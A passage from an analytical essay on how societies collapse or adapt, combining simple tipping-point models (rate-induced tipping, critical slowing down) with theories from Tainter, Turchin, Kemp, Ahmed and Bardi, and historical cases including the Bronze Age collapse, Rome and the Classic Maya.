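In the equation, μ sets both the speed of response and the distance between the stable state and the threshold. A real society, however, could have quick institutions and little room for error, or the reverse. Ashwin and colleagues separate the two properties in another model, where a system closes the gap between itself and its stable state at a rate proportional to the gap, and fails if the gap exceeds a fixed tolerance.

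In a hypothetical country, the climate zones are moving north and farmers are adapting with new seeds and wells. These close the gap between the crops and the climate at a rate of one-fifth a year, and the harvest fails if the gap passes 30 kilometres. If the zones move 5 kilometres a year, the gap settles at 25 kilometres (5 ÷ 0.2), and the farmers can cope for as long as they have seeds and water. If the zones move 8 kilometres a year, the gap grows towards 40 kilometres and passes 30 after about seven years, when the climate has moved 55 kilometres. The same farmers could have adapted safely to that shift if it had taken eleven years.

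They could survive the faster change by closing the gap at 30 per cent a year instead of 20, which would hold it below 27 kilometres. Or they could raise their tolerance above 40 kilometres, perhaps by storing grain or growing hardier crops. Raising their tolerance is useful when nobody can speed up the response.

A power grid is the best real example, because its operators are skilled, well informed and fully aware of the danger. Ritchie and colleagues describe a near miss in England after a football semi-final in 1990. The operators had prepared for high demand at the end of the match but had not allowed for extra time and penalties. When the match finally ended, demand rose so quickly that they had too little time to react. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the problem was the speed of the rise, not its peak. In their model of a grid, a fast enough rise in demand causes a blackout at a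 level the grid could have supplied if demand had risen slowly.

Fast learning can also help people avert disruption. *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and Anand, 2025) links a climate model to a model of how people copy one another's opinions. When the simulated people learned quickly enough, their efforts to cut emissions grew fast enough to delay or prevent a climate tipping point. This result comes from a model, not from data on real voters, but it rightly compares the speed of adaptation with the speed of disruption.

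Reversing a dangerous trend as fast as possible can also go wrong. Ritchie and colleagues found that a system close to a critical level may survive a slow reversal but tip during a fast one, because the reversal is itself a rapid change. For example, a country might ban a pesticide overnight because it is poisoning rivers. If farmers have no substitute, the ban could damage the food supply more than several more years of the pesticide would.

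### Why recovery slows near some tipping points

If societies could see a tipping point coming, they might slow the disruption in time. One possible warning sign, which follows from the two-state equation, is that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. As c falls towards −0.385, the valley that holds the system becomes flatter, so the force that pulls x back weakens. The table gives the numbers at three values of c.

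| Outside conditions (c) | Upper stable state | Sudden loss that would tip the system | Time to recover from half of a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 3.65 |

Between the first row and the last, the state falls by little more than a third, but recovery takes ten times as long. An observer would therefore learn more from timing recoveries than from watching only the state. Slow recovery also shows up in ordinary data. New disturbances arrive before earlier ones have faded, so the measurements vary more widely and each one resembles the last more closely.

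The signs have given advance warning of change in some lakes. Krueger and colleagues report that when researchers altered one lake's food web, the signs appeared more than a year before the lake finished changing. In another experiment, researchers stopped adding nutrients once the signs crossed a preset limit, and a growing algal bloom reversed. In records from five lakes that changed naturally, the signs often appeared, sometimes years ahead, but the different measures agreed poorly with one another. Researchers have since looked for the same slowing in the remains of past societies.

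The method fails on the second route because a random shock comes without warning. A country in the first row of the table recovers quickly from small troubles until the day it suffers a loss of 1.1. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) mentions a study in which researchers found no growth in variability before the abrupt climate shifts of the last ice age, and inferred from this that random fluctuations had caused them.

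Ashwin and colleagues point out that rate-induced tipping need not involve any loss of stability, so there is no general reason to expect a warning. They make an exception for steady drift of the kind in their equation with r and μ, and the arithmetic supports this. In that equation, the system recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 2√(μ − r). With μ = 1, the rate is 2 when r is 0, 1.41 when r is 0.5 and only 0.2 when r is 0.99. If the disruption sped up gradually, people could see recovery slowing. But if r jumped from 0.5 to 1.2, recovery would look healthy until the jump, and afterwards there would be no stable lag to measure.

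Fast change can also hide the first route. When conditions fall quickly past a critical level, the system stays near its old state for a while before it drops, which *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) calls rate-delayed tipping. People might then believe they had passed the critical level safely. Fast change also leaves time for fewer measurements, and it takes many to tell a real trend in variability from chance.

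The indicators can also give false alarms. Hagstrom and Levin explain that researchers often developed them on systems they already knew would tip, which makes the indicators look more reliable than they are. Some physical systems also recover more slowly before a smooth and reversible change. Slow recovery in a society would be a good reason to investigate, but not enough to predict a collapse.

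### Ahmed's planetary phase shift

The British writer Nafeez Ahmed applies these ideas to the whole world in *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework*. He argues that climate change, scarce energy, hunger, financial instability and political violence are symptoms of a single crisis in the way industrial civilisation works. He expects that civilisation to end before 2100 and a society without fossil fuels to follow. He thinks this change is inevitable but could result in either collapse or renewal.

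Ahmed bases this partly on history. He argues that societies have passed through a series of energy systems, from muscle power through farming and coal to oil, and that each brought a new social order that absorbed parts of the old one. He also borrows the adaptive cycle from ecology, in which a forest, for example, grows, matures and fills with dead wood, then burns and grows back, perhaps with different trees. He places the world in the second half of such a cycle, when the old order breaks up and its parts reorganise.

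The most useful part of Ahmed's framework is a feedback loop. Drought and expensive energy weaken a state and cause unrest. The government sends in soldiers, or drills for more oil to revive the economy, which either leaves the original problem unsolved or makes it worse. Ahmed gives the example of Syria, where a severe drought and falling oil revenue preceded the war, although researchers still dispute how much the drought contributed. The optimists in the previous section expect the response to a crisis to reduce the danger, but Ahmed expects the usual response to increase it, so they disagree about more than speed.

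His account fits the first route to tipping better than the third. The main causes he describes, the depletion of cheap fuel and the build-up of environmental damage, are gradual changes that would remove the old state whether they happened quickly or slowly. The feedback loop could speed them up, but his argument does not depend on rate-induced tipping.

A large number of simultaneous crises is not good evidence of a phase shift either, because crises can share some causes and still ease one by one. To show that a phase shift was under way, Ahmed would need evidence that the present order was losing its ability to sustain itself and that whatever replaced it would last. Suppose solar power drives out oil, and oil later becomes very cheap again. If people go back to petrol cars, the switch was only temporary. If they keep driving electric cars because the refineries have gone and every garage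 services electric motors, the change has the hysteresis that a phase shift requires. Such evidence might be available for one industry within a few decades, but it is hard even to say what to measure for civilisation as a whole. Ahmed's claim of inevitability goes well beyond what the general theory can support.

### The objection to borrowing physics for societies

Unlike lakes and magnets, people can redesign a failing system before it tips. Krueger and colleagues stress that people and organisations respond to expectations and incentives, and differ in their goals and power. They warn against applying a result from one kind of system to another without checking that its assumptions still hold. They also find that abruptness, hysteresis and predictability do not usually occur together, so a society that changes suddenly may still be able to change back.

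Research on American neighbourhoods shows how hard thresholds are to pin down. In the mid-twentieth century, many white residents left once the share of black residents passed some level, and the term "tipping point" comes from this pattern. Early studies found no universal threshold. Later ones found a threshold for each city, but it depended on racial attitudes, which changed over time. The mechanism also changed between 1970 and 2010, as tipping became less closely tied to those attitudes and more closely tied to whether people could find housing elsewhere. Since researchers struggle to find the threshold for a neighbourhood, they are unlikely to find one for a civilisation, and nobody has measured r or μ for any whole society.

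The equations can include some foresight. Suppose a society works harder as disruption speeds up, so that μ is 1 + 0.5r instead of a constant 1. The critical speed then doubles from 1 to 2, and the society survives the disruption of 1.2 that was fatal before. If μ rises as fast as r, no speed is fatal. But disruption can also damage the institutions that have to respond, by bankrupting them or driving out their staff. If μ is 1 − 0.5r, the critical speed drops to about 0.67. Much of the disagreement between the first two views is about which of these formulas is closer to the truth, which could differ from one disruption to another.

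A strong response can still fail if it comes too late. Suppose a society with μ = 1 meets a disruption of 1.2 and later raises μ to 1.6 through an emergency effort. To succeed, the effort must take effect within about 4.7 units of time. If it takes effect after three units, the society recovers and follows the disruption at a safe distance, but if it takes effect after five, the society has already fallen too far behind and fails.

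Foresight can also make things worse. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and may cause the failure they feared. Other people want a system to fail and look for its weak points. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) applies the two-state picture to science as a social institution. Sobkowicz adds an adversary of this kind because he thinks the models from engineering and ecology lack one. He leaves open whether science is near a tipping point, and says that researchers would first have to construct and test the warning signs.

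The best reply to the objection is that simple models can show what is possible, even if they can't show how likely it is. Ritchie and colleagues say their models are meant to explain kinds of behaviour, not to make numerical predictions. Most of the work also concerns systems with only a few variables, as *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) points out, whereas a civilisation has an enormous number. So the models cannot give the probability that fast disruption will break a society.

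People's past adaptation to larger but slower changes is weak evidence that they can adapt to a fast one, although it is a common argument for optimism. In the equation with r and μ, a system can survive a disruption of any size if it arrives slowly enough, yet fail under a much smaller one that arrives faster. Better evidence would come from comparing how quickly past disruptions arrived with how quickly the institutions of the time could respond.

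## The view that resilience wears away slowly before a sudden break

Some societies survive one drought and collapse in a later one that is no worse. In the two-state equation from the previous section, this can happen because worsening conditions reduce the loss the system can absorb.

The equation does not specify what wears a real society down. Researchers have blamed the increasing burden of organisation, rivalry within a growing elite, inequality, and the exhaustion of resources. They agree that the visible trigger matters less than the long decline before it.

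### Tainter's argument about complexity

Tainter thinks societies survive by solving problems, usually by adding something, such as a new tax, a larger army or another layer of officials. Each addition uses labour, food or fuel, and usually keeps using them after the problem has passed. People tend to start with the solutions that need the fewest resources and work best, so later ones achieve less. Tainter argues that after a certain point "higher amounts of this investment will yield smaller increments of return", in a passage from his 1988 book that *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) quotes at length.

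Suppose the invented river kingdom responds to each crisis by founding an office, and each office uses 10 units of grain a year. An early office repairs the main canal, while a late one checks the work of other inspectors. The reserve is the extra grain the offices bring in, minus the grain they use.

| Offices | Extra grain from the newest office | Extra grain from all offices | Cost of all offices | Reserve |
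|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 | 62 | 30 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 74 | 50 | 24 |
| 6 | 2 | 76 | 60 | 16 |

A drought that causes a loss of 22 units would ruin the kingdom if it had six offices, but not if it had two to five. Yet the harvest is largest with six offices, so a visitor who judged the kingdom by its granaries and civil service would think it was stronger than ever.

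The kingdom could save itself by closing the last two offices, which would bring the reserve back to 30. Tainter thinks societies rarely do this by choice, although his later account of Byzantium describes one that did. Societies can also find a new source of energy, for example through conquest or coal, which supports more offices until its own returns fall. If they do neither, he thinks collapse can even make economic sense, because people stop paying for an organisation that gives them little back.

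Tainter's Roman evidence includes the denarius, a coin whose silver content fell between the first and third centuries. He takes this as a sign that the empire could no longer afford its government. Bardi and colleagues point out that his 1988 book never mentions the depletion of Spain's silver mines, which could also have debased the coin. Evidence about modern societies is thin too. American regulations grew by about 2,500 pages a year between 1950 and 2000, but this measures only the cost of complexity, and the American economy grew more than fivefold in that time.

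### A model of labourers and administrators

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned Tainter's argument into a computer model. The simulated society has 400 members, which can represent family lines, with some of them randomly linked. All start as labourers who produce energy. Each round, a shock destroys part of their output, about 6 per cent on average but occasionally far more.

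If output per member falls below a set minimum, the society appoints one administrator. Administrators produce nothing themselves, but every labourer linked to one becomes more productive, and links to further administrators add nothing. After the first, each new administrator is the best-connected of the labourers already linked to an administrator. In the basic model, administrators never return to labouring. Early administrators therefore make many labourers more productive, while later ones mostly link to labourers who already have an administrator.

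In a draft with the same title, Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021) used a simpler formula, which makes it easier to find the turning points. Before any shock, output is

E = L + C^1.05

where L is the number of labourers without an administrator and C is the number with one. Suppose any two members have a 2 per cent chance of a link, and the society needs 400 units.

With no administrators, the society produces exactly 400 units, so any shock leads to an appointment. With average links, output peaks at about 420 units when there are 40 administrators. Even then, shocks of more than 5 per cent, which occur in nearly half of all rounds, cause a shortfall. Each further appointment now lowers output. Once there are 83 administrators, output is below 400 units even without a shock. The society then appoints another administrator in every round until it has no labourers left and produces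 nothing.

Schunck and colleagues conclude that collapse becomes more likely as complexity keeps rising in response to shocks. They also tested whether having members switch roles at random could prevent it. If more than one member switches per round on average, the society can last indefinitely unless it suffers a run of very large shocks. But in their example of such a society, slightly more than half the members end up as administrators and output settles at about half of what the society needs, which already counts as collapse under the basic-needs definition.

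Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on administrators returning to labour makes collapse inevitable in the basic model. The model shows only that collapse will eventually follow if energy is limited, problems keep coming, complexity takes resources to maintain and nobody can reduce it. It cannot show that any real society meets these conditions. The modelled society would stay near its peak if it dismissed any administrator whose appointment had lowered output. The model also leaves out population growth, competitors and the depletion of resources. Schunck and colleagues cite another simulation in which complex societies collapse less often, partly because the food supply limits the size of the warrior class. The two models differ on whether an elite can outgrow the resources that support it, and only historical evidence can settle that.

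### Structural-demographic theory

The American sociologist Jack Goldstone developed structural-demographic theory to explain the revolutions of early modern Europe and Asia, and Peter Turchin, who began as a population ecologist, extended it to other periods. They look for hardship among ordinary people, an elite with more members than there are elite positions, and a state that is running out of money.

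Each condition makes the others worse. When there are more workers than jobs, wages fall and employers grow richer. More families can then afford to educate their children for high office, but the number of offices grows slowly, and many of these children never get one. Some of the disappointed become leaders for the angry poor. Meanwhile the elite resists taxes and demands salaries and favours from the state, which goes into debt and can no longer afford to help the poor or pay its soldiers.

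Turchin multiplies measures of the three conditions to get an index of political stress. If each rises by half, the index more than triples (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). If one stays close to zero, the index stays low even if the others are high. He multiplies them because poor people without leaders or money may riot but seldom overthrow a solvent state.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulated the elite part of this theory for Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. When a state in the model annexes new farmland, the land can support three times as many people, and the warrior class grows accordingly. Battle deaths and new land relieve the pressure from growing warrior numbers as long as the state keeps conquering, but expansion eventually stops. When the warriors in any region reach 85 per cent of the number it can support, civil war splits the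 state in two.

Bennett's growth rate for warriors is 1.35 per cent a year, slowing as the land fills up. At that rate, a warrior population that starts at a third of its limit takes about 180 years to reach 85 per cent of it, if no warriors die in battle or move away. The state breaks up without a drought or an invasion, and its last peaceful year differs little from the year before.

In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin also forecast that political instability in the United States and western Europe was likely to grow over the following decade and peak around 2020. He pointed to stagnant wages, inequality, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees, and public debt. He also relied on a cycle of about fifty years in American unrest, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. He added that societies could still avert the trouble.

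In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against counts of demonstrations and riots, and found that both had risen in the United States and several western European countries. Large protests followed the murder of George Floyd that year, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Many commentators credited Turchin with predicting the unrest.

Turchin deserves some credit because he published the direction and date of his prediction in advance. But he did not say how much unrest would count as a success, he helped to judge the result himself, and three peaks are very few for establishing a cycle. The pandemic also contributed to the tension of 2020. His supporters can reply that the theory predicts when a society is vulnerable, not what will set it off, and that unrest was rising before the pandemic. Even so, he predicted unrest rather than collapse, and the United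 States could still feed and protect its people throughout.

### Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*

Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, puts inequality at the centre of his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls states and empires "Goliaths" because they dominate by force and are more fragile than they look. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes three conditions that Kemp thinks let Goliaths form. Rulers need resources they can seize and store, such as grain, and weapons that few people can own, such as bronze swords. Their subjects must also have nowhere else to go.

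Once a small group is in charge, its members compete for status, take more from everyone else and use the state to serve their own interests. When a drought or an invasion comes, the rulers are too busy protecting their position to respond well, and their subjects have little reason to help them. This resembles Turchin's account, and Kilian (2025) says in *The Cost of Greatness* that Kemp owes much of his analysis to Turchin.

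Kemp listed more than 300 states from the past five thousand years. For older settlements without written records, he infers inequality from the size of houses, the wealth in graves and monument building. One of his examples is Çatalhöyük, a large farming settlement in what is now Turkey. For about a thousand years its houses were much the same size, and men and women ate the same food. Then a standard measure of inequality doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the site was empty. Wismayer reports that signs of growing inequality preceded decline or collapse in almost every case.

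This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most states become more unequal as they grow rich, and every ancient empire eventually ended. If inequality rises in nine out of ten states, it will precede about nine out of ten collapses even if it does no harm. To show that inequality does harm, Kemp would need to compare states of similar size and age and find that the more equal ones lasted longer or recovered better.

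His most surprising claim is that collapse often left ordinary people better off, and his main example is Rome. According to Wismayer, people at the end of the Western Empire were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if the trend before Roman rule had continued, and they began to grow taller again only after the empire declined. But a trend in height can't continue forever, so the eight centimetres may exaggerate the harm. The later gain may also have come partly from plague and war, which left more land for each survivor, and the survivors' height doesn't measure the harm to those who died.

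Kemp also cites Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. Quoting figures from memory, he told Wismayer that maternal mortality fell by 30 per cent, overall mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent over the following decade. A fair test would compare Somalia with its neighbours over the same years, since health also improved in many countries whose governments survived. The decade also began with a famine that killed roughly 200,000 people.

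Part of the surprise comes from how Kemp defines collapse. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) quotes him defining it as the breakup of power systems, with losses of hierarchy, population density and captured energy. If people ate better after a state disappeared, they suffered no collapse in the basic-needs sense. His happier examples therefore show only that people can manage without a particular state, not without food or medicine.

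He does not expect the next collapse to be benign either. The abstract of his talk, NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), says that collapse usually benefits most people but that this "is set to change in the future". Modern people depend on distant suppliers and have forgotten how to live without them, and states now have nuclear weapons. According to Peace Magazine, he puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at between 20 and 50 per cent.

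Reviewers have found the history stronger than the conclusions. In Peace Magazine, Stephen Riggins, an emeritus professor, argues that Kemp exaggerates the harm inequality does, and doubts that a single theory can explain both fast and slow collapses. He also says Kemp contradicts his own claim that the modern world is only a more intense version of the past. The Irish Times review, *Goliath’s Curse* (2025), calls the book powerful but sometimes too sure of itself, and its remedies, which include citizens' assemblies, vague. In Resilience's *‘Goliath’s Curse’* (2026), Ted Trainer accepts Kemp's diagnosis but calls the final pages naive, because the elites who would have to approve the reforms would lose by them.

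### The Seneca effect

The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote that growth is slow but ruin is rapid. The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi named this pattern after Seneca, and he and his colleagues explain it with a model of resources.

The simplest version has only two parts, natural resources and an economy that uses them up. How much the economy extracts depends on the size of both, so extraction accelerates while the economy grows and slows as the resources run out. If the resources do not renew themselves, extraction falls about as fast as it rose.

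Bardi and colleagues then add a bureaucracy, which stands for all the unproductive parts of society, including the army and the court, and a stock of pollution. Both grow out of the economy, so they are still small while it is expanding. By the time resources run short, they drain the economy most heavily, so it usually shrinks faster than it grew. Cutting the bureaucracy at this stage doesn't restore the old prosperity, because the resources are gone.

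If real societies behave like this, people will have less time to respond during the decline than the long rise led them to expect. Bardi and colleagues cite records of imperial territory and economic output in which decline was often faster than growth, but Riggins says rapid collapses are rare. The model can fit very different histories. With some settings the bureaucracy disappears before the economy, which Bardi and colleagues compare to the Western Roman Empire, and with others it outlasts the economy, which they compare to the Eastern one. They chose these comparisons after seeing both outcomes, so neither is a real test of the model.

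### Whether these theories predict or only explain afterwards

Explanations that fit a famous collapse are easy to find. Historians have proposed more than 200 for the fall of Rome, and most fit at least some of the facts. Computer models have the same problem, as two models with quite different mechanisms fitted the same historical record about equally well. Bennett notes that an earlier version of his model accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in where large states stood over three thousand years. A rival model by Turchin and colleagues, in which states rise and fall as they gain and lose habits of cooperation, accounted for up to 65 per cent.

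All four theories also have to explain the evidence better than a simpler one, that societies fall when they happen to suffer a very large shock. According to Kilian, Kemp gives the average lifespan of a state as 326 years. We can't tell from that average alone whether resilience erodes, because states with a constant 0.3 per cent chance of ending each year would last about 333 years on average. Erosion would make the risk rise with age, as Kemp and his co-authors found it did over the first two centuries of a premodern state's life. But we couldn't tell from a rising risk alone which kind of erosion was responsible.

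Tainter's theory can be tested if researchers measure the returns to complexity before a shock. Among societies hit by similar shocks, those with the lowest returns should collapse most often. Evidence against the theory would be that returns made no difference, or that many societies cut their costs and recovered without first collapsing. Schunck and colleagues suggest another prediction to test, that societies should recover more slowly from ordinary setbacks as their returns fall. Without such measurements the theory is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a surviving society has not yet reached low returns or has found a new source of energy.

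Structural-demographic theory is easier to test, because researchers can measure wages, debts and the number of candidates for each post. Goldstone and Turchin would be wrong if countries with high scores on all three conditions stayed as calm over several decades as countries with low scores. In a serious test, researchers would publish the scores and expected unrest for many countries in advance, then let someone else judge the results.

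Kemp's main claim would fail if equal states broke down as often as unequal ones of the same size and age. His claim about the benefits of collapse would fail if a sample that included the worst cases, as well as Rome and Somalia, showed that health usually got worse after states fell.

Bardi's claim of a Seneca effect would fail if societies typically declined as slowly as they had grown. But anyone who tests it on collapses in Tainter's sense will find fast decline, because Tainter's definition excludes slow declines.

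Turchin's forecast is therefore the only real prediction among the four, and it concerned unrest. The theories are also poor guides to timing. In Bennett's model, pressure can build for well over a century before the break, and Tainter gives no interval between the peak of returns and collapse. Kemp gives a range for this century, but he has no set of past cases from which to calculate the odds, because the world has had only one global economy and it has not yet collapsed. Someone who accepted all these theories would still not know whether to expect a breakdown before or after a dangerous technology arrives.

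## What particular collapses and transitions show

The three views imply different patterns in the years before a collapse or transition. If societies see danger coming and adapt, those with warning and time should mostly have survived, perhaps in a new form. If disruption can be too fast for adaptation, some capable societies should have failed because they could not respond in time. If resilience declines slowly, reserves should have shrunk for a long time beforehand, and the final shock should resemble earlier ones the society survived.

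The table outlines five cases. The first three are famous collapses. In the other two, a society suffered an enormous shock or changed its whole political order without collapsing.

| Case | Main shock | Speed | What failed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, c. 1220–1170 BCE | Drought, war, raids and broken trade, in disputed proportions | About 50 years for the region, less for each state | The Greek palaces, the Hittite Empire, writing in Greece | Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia, the Phoenician ports |
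| Western Roman Empire, 376–476 CE | Invasions and civil wars | A century, in sudden steps | The western state, much long-distance trade | The eastern empire, Latin, the Church |
| Southern Maya lowlands, c. 750–1000 CE | Drought, unreliable rain and war | About two centuries | Divine kingship, most large southern cities | Northern cities, some southern communities, Maya languages |
| Europe in the Black Death, 1347–1352 | Plague | About five years | Serfdom in England, eventually | Most states, the Church, village farming |
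| Meiji Japan, 1853–1877 | Foreign warships and forced treaties | About 25 years | The shogun's government, the feudal domains, the samurai class | The throne, the villages, tax collection |

### The eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE

In the thirteenth century BCE, four large powers dominated the Near East: Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia and the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey. Small palace states in Greece, on the region's edge, traded with them. The powers often fought, but they also needed one another because their armies used bronze, which is made from copper and tin, and these metals almost never occur in the same place. In *Collections*, the historian Devereaux (2026) dates the core of the Late Bronze Age collapse to about 1220–1170 BCE.

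Nearly all the Greek palaces fell between about 1200 and 1180 BC. Ugarit, a major port on the Syrian coast, burned around 1190, after its king had written to his Hittite overlords begging for troops. By about 1170 the Hittite Empire was gone. Egypt fought off invaders whom modern scholars call the Sea Peoples, but its kings gradually lost power and central rule ended in the 1070s. Assyria shrank to its homeland and later became a great power again. Greece suffered most, with people leaving most of their towns, no longer putting up large stone buildings and forgetting how to write. When Greeks wrote again in the eighth century, they borrowed the alphabet of Phoenician traders from the coast of what is now Lebanon.

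Researchers disagree about how far drought explains the Late Bronze Age collapse. In *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis*, Kaniewski, Van Campo and colleagues (2013) used climate data from Cyprus to argue for drought as an explanation. But the dry period lasted about three centuries, and societies have often adapted to changes that slow.

In *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023) looked for short, severe droughts using the growth rings of juniper timbers, which are narrower in dry years. The timbers came from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of the Hittite capital, Hattusa. They treated the driest 6.25 per cent of years as probable harvest failures, because about that share of recent years near Gordion had too little rain for cereals. Between 1270 and 1135 BCE, such years were consecutive only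 once, for three years around 1198–1196 (the dates could be off by three years). Farmers in the region aimed to store enough for one bad year, and the Hittite heartland was too far from the sea to import grain in bulk.

If each year had an independent 6.25 per cent chance of being this dry, a run of three would begin about once in 4,000 years. The 701-year record contains three such runs, so very dry years seem to cluster, although some of the apparent clustering may come from trees that took more than a year to recover. Officials who knew only how often a single harvest failed would have badly underestimated the danger of three failures in a row.

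This fits the view that disruption can exceed people's ability to adapt, since the Hittites had long coped with ordinary droughts. But another of the three runs came in 1494–1492, when the kingdom was about 150 years old, and it survived. If the two droughts were equally severe, something else must have changed in between. Devereaux points to defeats by Assyria and Egypt and to the rising cost of war, which may have used up grain, money and goodwill. That would support the view that resilience wears away. However, the later drought may have been worse, since at least six of the twelve years from 1198 to 1187 were among the driest fifth in the record, leaving the Hittites little chance to refill their stores. Manning and colleagues accept that they cannot prove drought caused the collapse.

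The older explanation is invasion. *The Sea Peoples, from Cuneiform Tablets to Carbon Dating* treats migrating raiders as central to the collapse, though as the last step in a longer decline. Hattusa fits this explanation poorly, because the court had emptied the city before anyone burned it. The collapse may also have produced some of the raiders. When a Greek palace fell, its warriors lost their employer, and Devereaux suggests that many turned to piracy or went looking for a new home. The fall of each state could therefore expose its neighbours to raiders and refugees and deprive them of a trading partner.

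He also notes that the worst-hit regions, Greece and Anatolia, relied on rain for their crops, while Egypt and Mesopotamia had irrigation. This supports the drought theory but does not prove it, because Egypt and Mesopotamia were also the furthest from the first palaces to fall.

Some peoples gained when trade broke down. According to The Past's *After 1177 BC*, a review of a book by the archaeologist Eric Cline, the Phoenicians took over the Mediterranean trade routes and the Cypriots exported iron goods. *First evidence of bronze production in the Iron Age I southern Levant* describes how copper producers south of the Dead Sea also gained. The Assyrians, by contrast, took two centuries to recover.

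Recent archaeology has made the period around 1200 BCE look less violent. Millek (2023), in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, checked 153 destructions reported from that time and rejected 94 of them. At Tyre, excavators had found a layer of ash that probably came from cooking. In Athens, some supposedly destroyed houses turned out to be rubbish dumped on a staircase. Other sites had burned, but decades or centuries earlier or later, and some reports of destruction had no support in the excavators' own accounts.

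These corrections weaken the case for a wave of conquest, but they don't show that people fared well. People can abandon a town that was never burned, and the Greek palace states did end. Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, compares eight societies and concludes that some recovered, some transformed, and the Hittites and Mycenaean Greeks collapsed almost completely. He objects to calling the whole period a "transformation" because the word hides how much people may have suffered. Knapp and Manning (2016), in *Crisis in Context*, doubt that any single explanation can account for changes that happened at different times in different places.

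On balance, the Hittite case best supports the second view. The third may explain why the Hittites had so little left when the drought came, but nobody has measured their reserves.

### The western Roman Empire

In 376 CE, Goths fleeing the Huns crossed the Danube into the Roman Empire. Two years later they destroyed a Roman army at Adrianople and killed the emperor who led it. Other groups crossed the Rhine in 406. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage, and with it the taxes and grain of the richest western provinces. Five years later the western government admitted in a law that its revenue no longer covered the food and clothing of its troops. A huge expedition to retake Africa failed in 468, and in 476 a general in Italy deposed the last emperor there.

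When the Western Roman Empire lost a province, it also lost that province's taxes, so the government could afford fewer soldiers to defend the rest. This loop explains why the decline came in steps. The empire could hold its remaining land for years, then lose a province and be unable to protect the next one.

Distance slowed Rome's response to attacks on its frontier. History News Network's *Why Did Rome Fall?* estimates that Roman administration and armies moved at about 45 kilometres a day. If the nearest spare army was 1,800 kilometres from a breach, the call for help took forty days to arrive and the troops took another forty to march there. But Rome had lived with such delays for centuries, so they cannot by themselves explain why it failed in the fifth century.

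Scholars still disagree about whether the Western Roman Empire was weakening before the invasions. *Demographic-Structural Theory and the Roman Dominate* applies Turchin's theory and suggests that the West grew until about 350, then declined because a very large elite fought over its wealth. According to History & Policy (2006), historians once took for granted, on limited evidence, that the late Roman economy was failing. Field surveys have since found a busy countryside in many provinces in the fourth century. If the economy was healthy, the West is a much weaker example of slow erosion than people usually assume.

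The eastern half of the empire provides the best comparison. It had the same laws, army and style of government, so the cost of complexity, which Tainter blames for Rome's fall, does not explain why only the West fell. The East even suffered the first great defeat, when the Goths beat its army at Adrianople. But the Goths could not easily reach its richest provinces, Egypt, Syria and Anatolia, which lay behind the sea and the walls of Constantinople, so it could still pay for another army. The western elite may also have been richer and harder to tax, which would support the view that the West eroded slowly. With only two halves to compare, historians cannot separate the effect of geography from that of politics.

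How bad Rome's fall was depends on what one measures. Devereaux's earlier series, ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), finds much continuity in language, religion and literature, and some in institutions, since the new kingdoms kept parts of Roman government. Some historians describe a slow and nearly painless transformation. According to *The Fall of Rome* (Oxford University Press), the archaeology contradicts this, because western living standards fell dramatically between the fifth and seventh centuries, for peasants as well as kings. In many regions, tiled roofs and good pottery became rare. Under the basic-needs definition, this material evidence matters more than the survival of Latin, but poorer pottery does not show that most people went hungry.

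### The Classic Maya

Around 750 CE, dozens of city kingdoms shared the southern Maya lowlands, which cover northern Guatemala, Belize and part of southern Mexico. Their kings claimed divine status and put up dated stone monuments, which give archaeologists a rough calendar of the collapse. One city after another stopped making monuments, and most of the large southern cities emptied. The last monument at Tikal, one of the largest cities, dates from 869, and according to *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, monument building had ended everywhere by 998.

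*Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* reconstructs rainfall season by season from a mineral deposit in a cave in Belize. Between 700 and 800, there was severe drought and the timing of the rains became harder to predict. Maize farmers plant just before the wet season. They can learn to plant late if the rains always come late, but last year's experience is of little use if the rains come early one year and late the next. The optimists' argument depends on people getting reliable signals, and here the signals seem to have become less reliable.

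Drought alone cannot explain why Maya cities in the wetter south emptied, because those in the drier north flourished at the same time. *Northeast Yucatan hurricane activity during the Maya Classic and Postclassic periods* lists other likely causes, including overpopulation, deforestation and war between cities. Some places in Belize also kept their populations through the same droughts.

Archaeologists can't easily tell how many people died, because they estimate population by counting houses and dating the pottery in them, and a house looks much the same whether its owners starved or moved away. *Conceptualizing socio-hydrological drought processes* models the drought of 830 and finds that the population could have fallen by 80 per cent, or by much less with a faster recovery. Knowing how fast the population fell would help explain the loss. An 80 per cent fall over a century is about 1.6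 per cent a year, which could happen if families left a few at a time and had fewer children. The same fall over ten years is about 15 per cent a year, which suggests famine, war or flight. Pottery often dates a house only to within a century or so, which is too imprecise to distinguish a slow decline from a fast one.

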